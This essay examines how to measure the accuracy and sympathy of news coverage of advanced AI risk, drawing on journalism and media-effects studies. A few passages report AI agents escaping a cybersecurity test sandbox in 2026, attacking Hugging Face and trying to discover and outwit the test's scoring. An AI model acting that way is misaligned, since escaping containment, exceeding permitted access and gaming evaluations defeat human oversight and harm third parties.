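### Lists of typical errors

Campaigners have listed many errors that they think are typical of AI journalism, mostly ones that make advanced AI risk sound silly. One is the idea that the danger comes from machines with feelings. Conn objected to a *Slate* article that claimed an AI without feelings would be "unable to want to do anything at all". She gave the example of a robot programmed to rank reaching a destination above staying on a path. If something blocks the path, the robot will find another way around, with no emotional attachment to the destination. *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a page on common myths that FLI's president, Max Tegmark, wrote for the institute's website, similarly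 argues that people should worry about competent machines with the wrong goals, not evil or conscious ones. It adds that such a machine would need an internet connection but no robot body.

A *Popular Science* columnist also criticized reporters for treating celebrities as experts by repeatedly quoting Musk and Hawking, neither of whom worked on AI. This is a fair criticism of their sourcing, but quoting Hawking correctly is not an inaccuracy. FLI had given reporters a reason to mention both men by including them among the letter's prominent signatories.

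Other critics worry more about hype. In *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) argue that journalists typically err by making AI sound more capable than it is. The two Princeton computer scientists examined more than 50 articles from the *New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. Their pitfalls include exaggerating progress, treating company spokespeople as neutral, burying a product's limitations at the end of an article, and misreporting studies. For example, the *New York Times* cited a study as evidence that machine-learning systems improved students' results, but the study never mentioned machine learning.

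Both sides dislike pictures of robots in articles about software, but on other points they would score the same article differently. The first pitfall on Kapoor and Narayanan's list is describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, or implying that they may soon be able to. FLI considers that possibility the main reason for concern. A careful summary of Bostrom's argument would therefore contain an error by Kapoor and Narayanan's list but not by FLI's. A column claiming that machines can't have goals would be wrong according to Conn, but it would not obviously fall into any of the eighteen pitfalls.

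The lists reflect what their authors want readers to worry about. Conn worked for an organisation that campaigns about advanced AI risk. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, the blog post introducing Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist, argues that talk of AI wiping out humanity overshadows current problems such as bias. A researcher who used only one list would partly be measuring whether journalists had come to agree with its authors, though these views don't make either list wrong.

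The lists also don't show how common the errors are. Kapoor and Narayanan counted 19 problems in one *New York Times* article about educational software and nine in a CNN article about medical diagnosis, but these articles were examples. The researchers did not draw a random sample or report what proportion of articles contained each pitfall, so their results can't be used as a baseline for later years.

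Critics' complaints seem to have changed between 2015 and 2023. In 2015, *Popular Science* accused reporters of distorting what researchers had written. In 2023, *Fast Company Middle East* complained of "credulous coverage" of the extinction statement, saying journalists had not investigated how it came about and had let its signatories talk "schlocky science fiction" on television unchallenged. If both critics were right, reporters had become more faithful to their sources, since they were now repeating too much of what the signatories told them. But two complaints by two writers are very weak evidence of a trend, and a 22-word statement is much harder to misreport than a letter with a long attachment.

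### How researchers measured accuracy in climate and health news

Researchers in other fields have measured accuracy in large samples of articles. The best-known example is research on "false balance" in climate news, where reporters give about as much attention to people who deny human-caused warming as to the scientists who have demonstrated it. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff drew a random sample of 636 articles published between 1988 and 2002 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. About 53% of the articles they coded gave roughly equal attention to both views. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution to warming.

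Later studies repeated this analysis. *Flogging a Dead Norm?* (Boykoff, 2007) found that coverage in American newspapers still diverged significantly from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004, but that the divergence declined in the next two years. *Balance as Bias, Resolute on the Retreat?* (McAllister et al., 2021) examined 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in newspapers from five countries, and classified 90% as accurately representing the human contribution to climate change. Because the later study covered different newspapers and countries, the change from 2002 to 2019 is not a precise measure of improvement, but it is far better evidence than anyone's impression. The 2021 paper also warned that the debate had moved from denying the science to undermining particular climate policies, which a coding scheme designed for the earlier error would miss.

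The method worked because climate scientists agreed on the main question, so the Boykoffs could treat equal attention to both sides as a mistake. It would not work for advanced AI risk, because a 2015 article that gave equal space to Bostrom and to Etzioni, who thought the worry misplaced, might have fairly represented a divided field.

Studies of health news are a better model because many compare articles with their sources. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Association Between Exaggeration in Health Related Science News and Academic Press Releases*, compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the scientific papers they described and with any related news stories, 668 in total. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: giving readers more direct advice than the paper did, presenting a correlation as a cause, and applying results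 from animals to people.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the press release did | News stories that contained it, if the press release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causes | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

This suggests that many of the exaggerations blamed on journalists began with the universities, although the study was observational and can't prove that the press releases caused them. Anyone scoring AI coverage should likewise collect the announcements that reporters received. Galef's announcement was as restrained as the letter, so CNET itself seems to have added the supercomputer that enslaves mankind.

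*Media Reporting of Health Interventions* (Wilson, Bonevski and colleagues, 2009) tracked the accuracy of 1,230 Australian news stories from March 2004 to June 2008. Two reviewers independently rated each story on ten criteria, such as whether it mentioned a treatment's possible harms and whether it put numbers on the benefits. Each story's score was the percentage of applicable criteria it met. Broadsheet newspapers averaged 58%, and online news outlets 48%. The method was sensitive enough to detect an improvement of about five percentage points in online outlets over the period, but the increase for all media together was small enough to be due to chance.

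### A study that could test the claim

Nobody seems to have published a study that scored articles about advanced AI risk for accuracy over several years. Research on the quality of AI coverage often collects opinions instead. For instance, Fermiano and Goerg surveyed 90 journalists from 32 countries and interviewed 12 experts in 2024 for *From Hype to Reality*, a report for the Pulitzer Center. They concluded that discussion of AI leans positive and often overlooks harm, and that sensational stories distract from immediate problems. Half of the journalists had never written about AI, and a single survey can't show whether coverage had improved.

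The claim that coverage became more accurate therefore rests on the impression that Open Philanthropy's staff recorded in 2017, and on whatever individual readers remember. To test it properly, a researcher could choose a fixed list of outlets with complete archives, search them broadly for every year from 2014 to 2026, and discard articles that are mainly about autonomous weapons or other subjects. The researcher would then draw 200 of the remaining articles at random for each year, or take all of them in years with fewer than 200. If two people each spent 20 minutes scoring every article, 2,600 articles would take only about 1,700 hours, or roughly one full-time job for a year.

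The coders would need the source for each article and a short scoring sheet, perhaps like this:

| Question | What the coder compares the article with |
|---|---|
| Does the headline or summary make a claim that the source doesn't? | The letter, paper or interview |
| Does the article change a number, a date or a named person's position? | The letter, paper or interview |
| Does it attribute to its source a fear of evil or conscious machines that the source doesn't express? | The letter, paper or interview |
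| Does it claim that nearly all AI researchers hold a view on which they are divided? | The latest survey published before the article |
| Does it claim that an AI system did something it had not done? | A record of events up to that date |

For each error, coders should also record whether it makes the danger seem larger or smaller. If reporters stopped wrongly describing supercomputers as sociopathic and started wrongly claiming that no expert was worried, the total number of errors might stay the same even though the coverage had shifted from overstating the danger to understating it.

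The coders shouldn't know when an article appeared, because someone who believes that coverage improved may read later articles more generously. For the three questions about fidelity, an assistant could remove the date, the outlet's name and the names of products such as ChatGPT from both the article and its source. The content of some articles will still reveal their date, so the coders should guess each article's year. If they usually guess right, the blinding has failed. The other two questions depend on the date, so different people should answer them. It would also help to recruit some coders who worry about advanced AI risk and some who don't, and to report their agreement on each question using kappa. A language model could do part of the work if the researcher corrected for its errors, but its judgments of what experts believe would not be neutral. Kauk found that such models produce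 their own estimate of about 10%.

Suppose the coders find at least one error in 80 of the 200 articles from 2015 (40%) and in 50 of the 200 from 2025 (25%). The drop is 15 percentage points, and its margin of error at the usual 95% level is:

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.09, or 9 points

The true drop would probably be between 6 and 24 points, so coverage would almost certainly have become more accurate by this measure. With only 50 articles a year, the margin would be 18 points, and chance could explain the same result. A smaller improvement, from 40% to 35%, would need more than 700 articles a year to be clearly distinguishable from chance, and there may not have been that many in 2015.

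### When the facts change

AI has changed so much since 2015 that a claim that was once speculation can later be reported as news. For example, an article in 2015 could have warned that AI programs might one day escape from a test and attack another company's computers without being told to. That would have been conjecture at the time. Russell and colleagues thought that AI-based cyberattacks "may be extremely effective" in the long term, and suggested research on "containers" for AI systems that might misbehave, but they had no actual case to describe.

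SMARTmania's Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face. Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and outwit it. The Los Angeles Times could therefore report as fact that 700 agents had "hacked into a rival company to solve a problem". The number is right, but "rival" is an odd word for Hugging Face because it hosts other people's models.

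Under the first pitfall in Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 checklist, that sentence would count as an error because it describes AI systems acting without human supervision. If 10% of articles described such actions in 2022 and 30% did in 2026, when all of them were correct, a coder who applied the checklist mechanically would report that this error had tripled, even though journalists had only kept up with events.

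Sceptical coverage can become just as outdated. Selman told *Popular Science* in 2015 that it was "much less clear" whether computers would become great programmers or mathematicians, and that the barriers might be fundamental. The columnist quoted a suitable expert, and Selman's caution was reasonable, but by September 2026 the Los Angeles Times was reporting that people were using AI to answer mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

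The fairest solution is to judge each article by what people could have known when it appeared, and to record separately how its claims turned out. The invented article from 2015 would count as accurate for its time if it presented the attack as a possibility, but not if it claimed that AI could already carry out such attacks. With hindsight, its prediction of the attack would also count as correct, but the attack on Hugging Face would not confirm any further prediction of human extinction. The same rule applies to reports of expert opinion. A reporter who wrote in the summer of 2026 that the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% was citing the latest published survey, even though researchers had already given AI Impacts a higher figure more than a year earlier.

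## Sympathy: whether articles treat the concern as reasonable

An article is sympathetic if it presents a concern about AI as one that a reasonable person could hold. An article can quote a scientist's warning correctly, get every fact right, and still lack sympathy because it leaves readers thinking the scientist is a crank.

Sympathy is different from tone. In 2023 the *Guardian* published an opinion piece by the novelist Stephen Marche under a headline saying that the apocalypse wasn't coming. He called talk of extinction "silly" and "a distraction", as Horváthová (2025) notes in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's thesis at the London School of Economics. Marche was more hopeful about the future than most people who write about extinction, but he had hardly any sympathy for those who fear it.

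Sympathy is separate from accuracy too. Horváthová also analysed a *Daily Mail* feature from the same year about whether AI could destroy humanity. Its writer called Elon Musk and other worried technologists "tech world luminaries", used the paperclip example, and suggested abandoning AI development altogether. The feature was highly sympathetic, but its headline claimed that some computers now appear to have minds of their own, which encourages the idea of conscious machines that FLI's page on common myths tries to correct.

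Sympathy does not require agreement either. In September 2026 a commentator in the *Indian Express* doubted Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, because no empirical method exists for calculating such odds. The commentator still argued that rejecting a forecast is no reason to reject precautions, according to *«Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества»*, a round-up of the world's press in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

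### What coders can look for

Coders can record several signs of sympathy separately instead of relying on a general impression. One is how the writer introduces the people who are worried. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), the technology writer Karl Bode described Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, as a 27-year-old with only four months at the company. Coxon's length of service is relevant, but Bode's added remark that it was barely long enough to learn the lunch menu is ridicule, which coders should record as a separate sign.

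Another sign is whether the article explains the argument. Horváthová found that the five articles she studied closely gave little space to how AI might cause extinction. They typically quoted an influential person on the danger and then moved on. The *Independent*'s 439-word report on the extinction statement, for example, quoted several prominent figures. Such coverage treats the concern with respect, but readers who learn only that important people are worried can't judge whether those people have good reasons.

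Coders should also record any motives the writer attributes to worried people. A column in *Mint*, an Indian business newspaper, suggested that AI companies talk about danger to attract investors. Mentioning a motive isn't always unsympathetic, since the *Indian Express* commentator also pointed out that the people issuing warnings had commercial interests. The coding rule should depend on whether the writer uses the motive to avoid discussing the argument.

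Finally, it matters whether an article appeared in the news or the opinion pages. A newspaper vouches for the claim that the danger is real when a news reporter makes it in her own words, but an editor who prints a campaigner's essay has only decided that the view is worth publishing.

Researchers can combine some of these signs through stance coding, in which coders record who makes each statement in an article and what position the speaker takes. They have to specify what the position is about. Here are four statements from an invented article about a researcher's resignation:

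| Speaker | Statement | Stance on AI | Stance on the concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | "Nobody may be able to control the next generation of these systems." | Negative | Supports it |
| Company spokesman | "AI will cure terrible diseases, and we take this risk very seriously." | Positive | Supports it |
| Professor | "These programs are far too unreliable to take over anything." | Negative | Rejects it |
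| Reporter | "The doomsday cult has found its latest prophet." | None | Rejects it, with ridicule |

A coder who recorded only stances on AI would put the researcher and the professor on the same side, although they disagree about the danger. Counting stances on the concern would make the article look balanced, with two for and two against, even though the reporter's sentence affects how readers take everything the researcher says. Coders should therefore also rate the whole article, perhaps from 1 for presenting the concern as absurd or dishonest to 5 for presenting it as reasonable and explaining why.

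### Who gets a voice in AI news

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) applied stance coding to AI news in general. The study used one quality newspaper and one tabloid each from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States, covering November 2020 to November 2022. Of the 2,594 articles found, 1,588 offered some interpretation of AI. Eleven trained coders recorded each interpretation, who put it forward and, where it applied, whether it was for or against AI.

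Zai and colleagues then tried to get the same results with software. One program picked out the names of people and organisations that were the subject of a sentence, and two of the researchers sorted these into groups such as politicians and scientists. Another program grouped the text into topics and estimated how positive or negative each one was. The two methods gave very different pictures of who speaks about AI:

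| Group | Share according to coders | Share according to software |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |

(Smaller groups, such as citizens and the courts, make up the rest.)

Zai and colleagues think the software missed journalists because they rarely name themselves. A reporter who writes that AI will transform medicine is interpreting AI, but the sentence doesn't name the reporter. The software also counted people who were mentioned without speaking. If an article says the prime minister visited a laboratory, she is the subject of the sentence even if she said nothing about AI.

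The paper also reports no significant difference between the two methods, which must be a mistake. It gives a chi-square of 56.2 with seven degrees of freedom, and a value that high would occur by chance less than once in a million times, not 22% of the time as printed.

The coders' results and the software's matched more closely on subjects than on positions. In both, the most common of the researchers' six interpretations was progress, meaning AI's practical uses and the specific harms it might do, and the rarest was ethics. But on progress and the economy, the coders classified most positions as favourable, while the software classified most as unfavourable. Zai and colleagues attribute this difference to the software reacting to emotional words without taking account of their context.

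The category closest to advanced AI risk is "boon and bane", which combines euphoria about AI with fear that it will overpower or exterminate people. According to the coders, politicians and business people who spoke in these terms were the most euphoric. Civil society (campaign groups, citizens and experts from outside science) was more often apocalyptic. Scientists seemed more hopeful than fearful. It is unclear from the software's results whether hope or fear was more common overall, partly because the paper contradicts itself about which method found more euphoria.

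None of this measures sympathy for people worried about advanced AI risk. The articles end 13 days before ChatGPT's launch, and a newspaper can quote someone in order to mock them. But if journalists supply almost two-thirds of the interpretation, a study of sympathy that counts only quoted experts will miss most of the evidence. Software of this kind would be a poor substitute for reading the articles, because it is worst at detecting the journalist's own voice.

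### Signs that the concern became respectable

The Overton window is the range of ideas that people can express in public without seeming extreme. *The Overton Window widens*, the forum post of March 2023, was meant to reassure readers who were nervous about saying that AI might overpower humanity. It points out that major newspapers, famous people and the heads of AI companies were now saying so openly.

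The author searched for an hour and asked Facebook friends and members of several Slack channels for examples. The resulting list has about a dozen articles, many of them opinion pieces, including a *New York Times* column by Ezra Klein and a blog post by Bill Gates. The co-author of another listed article welcomed the trend in the comments. The list also includes a CNN article about racist and sexist AI, which the author admits is about short-term risks. The examples still show that editors at several large outlets would publish the concern, which was enough for the author's purpose of reassuring nervous readers.

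The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), a magazine about the press, provides a better sign because it was advising journalists, not campaigners. CJR's *Q&A* (2023), published a week after the extinction statement, interviews John Mecklin, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which is best known for covering nuclear weapons. The introduction argues that although experts disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence, their debate is itself a reason to cover AI as an existential question. It also gives the opposing view that company bosses exaggerate the threat to make themselves sound powerful and responsible.

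Mecklin was more reserved than this introduction. He thought the warnings would be useful if they made governments take AI's possible harms seriously, but stressed that scientists disagreed about whether machine superintelligence would ever exist. He also defended a colleague's article, which reported the statement alongside the suspicion that such warnings distract from present problems. CJR and Mecklin both treated the concern as reasonable without endorsing it. But the *Bulletin* exists to cover threats to civilisation, so its editor's attitude is a poor guide to other editors' attitudes.

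A list of sympathetic articles doesn't show whether the typical article has become more sympathetic, because it leaves out the total number of articles published. Suppose newspapers publish 50 articles about advanced AI risk one year and 1,000 a few years later, and 20% are sympathetic in both years. Someone who collects the sympathetic articles will find that they rose from 10 to 200, and a critic who collects the unsympathetic ones will find that they rose from 40 to 800.

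Horváthová started from a full search of the British press for the six months after ChatGPT's launch. She found 423 articles and kept 196 from 33 newspapers after removing irrelevant ones. Most mentioned existential risk only in passing, and they ranged from reinforcing the idea to criticising it. She did not count how many took each position, and her definition of existential risk also included autonomous weapons. Nobody seems to have published a count of sympathetic articles in a fixed set of newspapers covering the years since 2015.

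### Panic, or too much trust in the industry

Nirit Weiss-Blatt thinks the press took the concern far too seriously. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) argues that extreme claims spread from British tabloids to prestigious newspapers in 2023 and crowded out calmer discussion. The signs of panic it lists include quasi-religious language, repeated references to dystopian films, demands for sweeping controls on technology, and a failure to mention the drawbacks of those controls.

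Some of their examples of extreme rhetoric clearly qualify. In an essay for *TIME*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote that governments should be willing to bomb data centres that broke an international ban. But they also include a passage in which Max Tegmark makes a point about competent machines with the wrong goals that he also makes on his page of common myths. That point is a fair summary of Bostrom's argument. A coder who counted such passages as panic couldn't tell whether articles had become more hysterical or had started explaining the argument.

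Most of their examples are also essays and opinion pieces, and one comes from its author's own newsletter, so they have the same weakness as the list in *The Overton Window widens*. A count of headlines gives slightly better support. Roe and Perkins classified 248 of 671 British headlines from early 2023 (37%) as "impending danger", though the danger was not necessarily extinction.

In Freethink, Weiss-Blatt offers evidence that editors have an incentive to publish frightening stories about AI. Steve Rose of the *Guardian* said that his article on AI's worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one on the best cases. A *Financial Times* essay calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the paper's website the day it appeared. Several journalists also told her that readers pay more attention to bad news. But the same incentive existed in 2015,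 so it can't by itself explain a change since then.

She also complains that reporters rarely mention who funds the people giving warnings. She wants readers to know about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and about the overlapping rationalist community. Both have had wealthy donors who paid for much of the work on AI risk. This is useful context, but she also writes that "the validity of the claims hardly matters" by now. Here she seems to use the funding as a substitute for assessing the argument, although a rich donor's support doesn't make a claim false.

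The complaint about missing context is now harder to defend. ynet's *אפילו המפתחים מפחדים*, an Israeli news article from around the start of October 2026, describes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation into how effective altruism shaped Anthropic's attitude to safety. The investigation found that some early employees had considered buying remote land as a refuge in case AI got out of control. A major newspaper was providing the context Weiss-Blatt had asked for, though one investigation doesn't prove that such reporting is now common.

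The critics Thierer and Barkley have a stake in how the press covers AI, as FLI does, because they argue that frightening language leads to rules that suppress useful innovation. Thierer works for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Barkley for the Abundance Institute, which published the report. Weiss-Blatt has also written that the mood later shifted from seeing AI as a threat towards seeing it as an opportunity, so even her account does not describe a panic that kept growing.

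The Reuters Institute makes nearly the opposite complaint, that journalists are too quick to believe what AI companies tell them. Rasmus Nielsen, its director at the time, cites a 2018 study of British news in which nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities. Nielsen co-wrote that study, but he also cites Canadian researchers who found very few critical voices in established media, and a review of 30 studies that mostly found positive assessments of AI.

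Zai and colleagues' results support this only in part. Excluding journalists, business people supplied about 36% of the interpretations and scientists about 31%, a much smaller gap than in the British study. The two studies counted different things, so the smaller gap doesn't show that scientists' share grew. Most of Nielsen's evidence also predates ChatGPT and concerns AI in general, and he accepts that some coverage of extinction is sensationalist.

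Horváthová argues that articles about extinction itself are too credulous. She criticises the *Independent* for quoting industry leaders without questioning their intentions, and argues that such articles distract readers from the power of large companies. She states openly that her politics are left-wing and that she opposes the focus on distant dangers. Her readings of the five articles are still useful, but she chose the articles to cover a range of themes, not to be typical. She also wrongly describes Bostrom as FLI's founder, an error that matters in a study of who promotes the idea.

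If company bosses warn that AI might kill everyone and reporters repeat the warning without questioning it, the coverage is both sympathetic to the concern and led by industry. Weiss-Blatt would call such articles panic, and Nielsen could call the same articles uncritical. So a coder should record separately whether an article treats a warning as reasonable and whether the reporter checked it.

### The press reaction of September 2026

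This distinction became important in September 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies were among those giving warnings. Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he feared that it and its competitors were building self-improving tools that could destroy humanity. Hubinger published his estimate, and their colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival.

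The *Wall Street Journal* covered all three in a long feature, which other newspapers reprinted, including the Hindustan Times as *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. The Journal's reporters wrote, in their own words, that warnings from inside the companies were "proof" that the dangers were "potentially immense". This goes further than treating the concern as reasonable. Employees' warnings are evidence, especially when speaking out may cost them money, but sincere insiders can be wrong. The feature's other reasons for concern, including the attack on Hugging Face, are stronger grounds for thinking that companies can lose control of their systems.

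A day later, *TIME* published Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, with a subtitle about "the industry's growing alarm" and the struggle to act on it. The subtitle is less lurid than the magazine's 2023 cover, "The End of Humanity", makes clear who is worried, and implies that the warnings deserve action. But two hand-picked headlines are weak evidence of a trend.

Opinion writers in several countries also took the warnings seriously, judging by the extracts that Kommersant translated. A columnist in the German magazine *Der Spiegel* wrote that six months earlier he would probably have dismissed such talk as publicity through fear, but that he had changed his mind because AI agents had since carried out illegal attacks that nobody controlled. His account is unusually valuable because it compares one writer's attitude at two times, although it relies on his memory of the earlier one.

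An article can be sympathetic to the concern while being hostile to the people who raise it. A columnist in the London *Times* noted the obvious self-interest of technology bosses, but still thought it natural to fear a technology whose inner workings scientists understand less and less. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accepted that loss of control was a danger facing all humanity, but argued that Americans were using safety as a pretext for holding back China.

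Kommersant concluded that commentators weren't questioning whether the problem existed, but its round-up covers only five newspapers and magazines, and critics elsewhere were much less impressed.

The columnist in Mint, who has written a book about persuasion, argued that the warnings served as advertising. AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and stories about agents that could attack another company made the technology seem powerful. Admitting the risks first also made the companies look responsible. This is possible, and a company's bosses could benefit from a warning even if they believed it. But the columnist gave no evidence that anyone had planned it, and the theory explains warnings from bosses better than warnings from employees who resign. He also claimed that nobody writes articles about the lethal potential of atomic energy, but the *Bulletin of the Atomic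 Scientists* publishes such articles. The column nevertheless ends by accepting that AI agents may soon be able to do unprecedented harm.

Bode was angrier, and accused the press of falsely telling the public that software had become conscious and was about to kill everyone. He criticised the *New York Times* for presenting Coxon as a brave whistleblower, and argued that the story suited technology companies and drew attention away from corruption, pollution and harm to workers. He was right to ask what Coxon's evidence was, since a resignation doesn't show that extinction is likely. But he said Coxon believed software had "gone sentient", whereas the *Wall Street Journal* described a fear of self-improving tools, which need not be conscious. Bode also acknowledged that recent attacks by AI agents had prompted Coxon's warning, which makes it harder to call the warning baseless.

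September's coverage suggests that in 2026 a journalist could treat the concern as reasonable in a leading newspaper's news pages, and that critics still felt free to ridicule it. Showing how the balance had changed since 2015 would require comparable samples from 2015 and 2026.

### Whether more sympathy is an improvement

People in AI safety tend to see more sympathetic coverage as an improvement. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible would see the same change as a decline, much as a doctor would if newspapers became more respectful towards people who think vaccines cause autism.

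The comparison with vaccines is weak because AI researchers are divided. Even allowing for the low response rate, the AI Impacts surveys make it hard to dismiss the worry as unreasonable. They support a modest amount of sympathy, but they don't oblige reporters to accept every forecast or give extinction more space than other harms.

Even on a forum where many people take the risk seriously, some readers of *The Overton Window widens* disliked the trend it described. One expected people to come away with too bleak a view, because bad news gets more attention than good. Another had liked AI safety when it meant research on making systems reliable, but thought it had become a movement of fear and opposition to progress.

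Coders can avoid deciding who is right by reporting sympathy as a description, without calling a rise an improvement. They can also apply the same scale to the other side, and rate how fairly each article treats people who think the danger is exaggerated. Suppose they obtain these invented results:

| | 2015 | 2026, first case | 2026, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles that treat worried people as reasonable | 30% | 60% | 60% |
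| Articles that treat sceptics as reasonable | 60% | 30% | 70% |

In the first case, journalists have changed sides. Whether this is progress depends on how dangerous AI is, which can't be learned from studying newspapers. In the second, they have become fairer to both groups, which worried and sceptical readers could both welcome.

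## Whether news coverage shows what the public thinks

Researchers sometimes study newspapers to find out what ordinary people believe. The title of Fast and Horvitz's study refers to the public perception of AI, but they analyzed thirty years of *New York Times* articles. They say they used the newspaper as "a proxy for public opinion and engagement" because no other collection of texts reaches so far back. They found more articles about losing control of AI and took this to suggest "an increase in public belief" that people may soon be able to build dangerous AI systems.

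Inferring public opinion from news coverage usually depends on two assumptions. The first is that readers think and talk more about whatever newspapers cover more. The second is that readers adopt the press's frames, so that someone who reads about machines escaping human control comes to see AI as something that might escape. Readers could do one without the other. If newspapers wrote about extinction from AI every day, everyone might discuss it, but most people might still dismiss the idea.

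Newspapers could also match public opinion because editors compete for readers and print what already interests those readers. In that case, newspaper text would be a reasonable guide to opinion even if no article changed anyone's mind.

### The comparison with Reddit

Fast and Horvitz checked their assumption on Reddit, a large discussion website. They used the *New York Times* paragraphs that their paid workers had already labelled to train a classifier to recognise text about loss of control. The classifier gave each word a weight and turned the total into a probability. They ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence" and counted only posts with a probability above 90%. The share of these posts changed over time in much the same way as the share of articles about loss of control in the newspaper.

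This makes it unlikely that the newspaper's trend came only from its editors' tastes. But Reddit users aren't a random sample of the public, and the classifier counted posts, so one person who wrote fifty posts had the same effect as fifty people who wrote one each. A post that ridiculed the idea of losing control of AI could also count, because the classifier identified posts by subject, whether or not the writer believed the idea.

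The check also does not show that readers got their worries from the press. Reddit users often post links to news articles and discuss them, so some of these posts may simply have been reactions to newspaper stories. Newspapers and Reddit users could also have responded separately to the same events, such as Hawking's interview or the release of a film about a dangerous robot.

Fast and Horvitz tested the classifier by reading 100 Reddit posts and found a precision of 0.8, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. They did not report recall. Because the classifier had learned from newspaper paragraphs, it would have been best at finding posts that sounded like newspapers. If Reddit users picked up journalists' vocabulary between 2010 and 2015, the classifier would have found more of their posts about loss of control even if they were no more worried than before.

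Fast and Horvitz replicated only this finding. They did not check whether Reddit users were also more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, as the newspaper's coverage was.

### Whether coverage changes what people discuss

The strongest evidence that coverage influences public discussion comes from an experiment on topics other than AI. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiment. For each trial, the researchers chose a policy area, such as immigration or climate, and two to five outlets volunteered to cover it together. The journalists picked a specific subject within that area and wrote their articles as usual, but avoided breaking news.

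The researchers then chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and picked one at random for publication. In the other week, the outlets carried on as normal. The Reddit comparison is hard to interpret because an outside event might prompt both news articles and online discussion. Random selection avoids this problem because such an event can't affect which week is picked.

Articles published by about three small outlets increased Twitter discussion of the whole policy area by 13,166 posts over a week, or about 62.7% of a normal day's volume. These figures imply about 21,000 posts on a normal day and 147,000 in a normal week, so the rise over the whole week was about 9%. That is still a lot for so few small outlets. The Harvard Gazette reported a rise of more than 62% in discussion, which makes the effect sound larger than it was. It also reported that the articles could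 swing the balance of opinion in the discussion by several percentage points.

The experiment's 11 policy areas included jobs but not AI. An article about extinction might have a larger effect because the idea is startling, or a smaller one because fewer people have a settled interest in the subject. The experiment also measured what people posted, and the balance of opinion on Twitter can shift because different people join in, even if no one changes their mind.

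Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, looked at readers' beliefs directly. They worked with Focus Online, one of Germany's largest news sites, to show consenting visitors an imitation of its homepage with top stories that the researchers controlled. Some visitors read a true story that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row, and others read a false story that it had risen. The researchers corrected the false story immediately afterwards.

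The story had a very large effect on what readers believed the facts were. Of those who saw the true version, 68.5% said that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw the false one. But the two groups hardly differed in how safe they felt walking alone after dark or in their support for facial recognition in public places. Three further experiments, on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap, gave similar results. More than 15,000 people took part in the four experiments.

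If AI stories work the same way, readers might learn from an article how likely AI researchers think human extinction is, without becoming more frightened or more willing to support a pause. However, the participants saw only one page briefly. Years of coverage could have effects that one story doesn't.

### Experiments with news about AI

Researchers have also tested the effects of AI coverage specifically, and their results differ partly because they tested different things.

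For the master's thesis *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) gave each of 176 American students one of four versions of a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions. One version described the benefits (the "social progress" frame), another the dangers (the "Pandora's box" frame), a third both, and a fourth neither. The students then answered questions about their feelings and opinions, including how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

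The frames had no detectable effect on that worry, on how safe the students thought AI was, or on any of their other opinions. The only significant result was that the two frames together seemed to make students more hopeful and enthusiastic. But Obozintsev ran about 36 tests, so one or two would be expected to look significant by chance even if the frames had no effect.

This is weak evidence that frames don't matter. Only about 44 students read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and Obozintsev did not check that they had read the article. The dangers in the article were also too mild to give readers much reason to worry about human extinction. It warned that insurers might raise fees for customers who seemed depressed and that employers might reprimand bored staff.

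When an open question asked what they thought of when they heard about AI, most of the students mentioned a threat to humanity, whichever version they had read. Some named the *Terminator* films or a robot apocalypse. Yet when Obozintsev analysed 64 stories from three American newspapers and CNN, 43 had the social progress frame and only 21 had the Pandora's box frame. Those stories would have been a poor guide to the students' answers. The students may have got the idea from films, as Obozintsev suggests. But people do not necessarily believe the first thing that comes to mind. When asked whether machines may become smart enough to control humans, the students gave an average answer of 3.22 on a five-point scale, barely above neutral.

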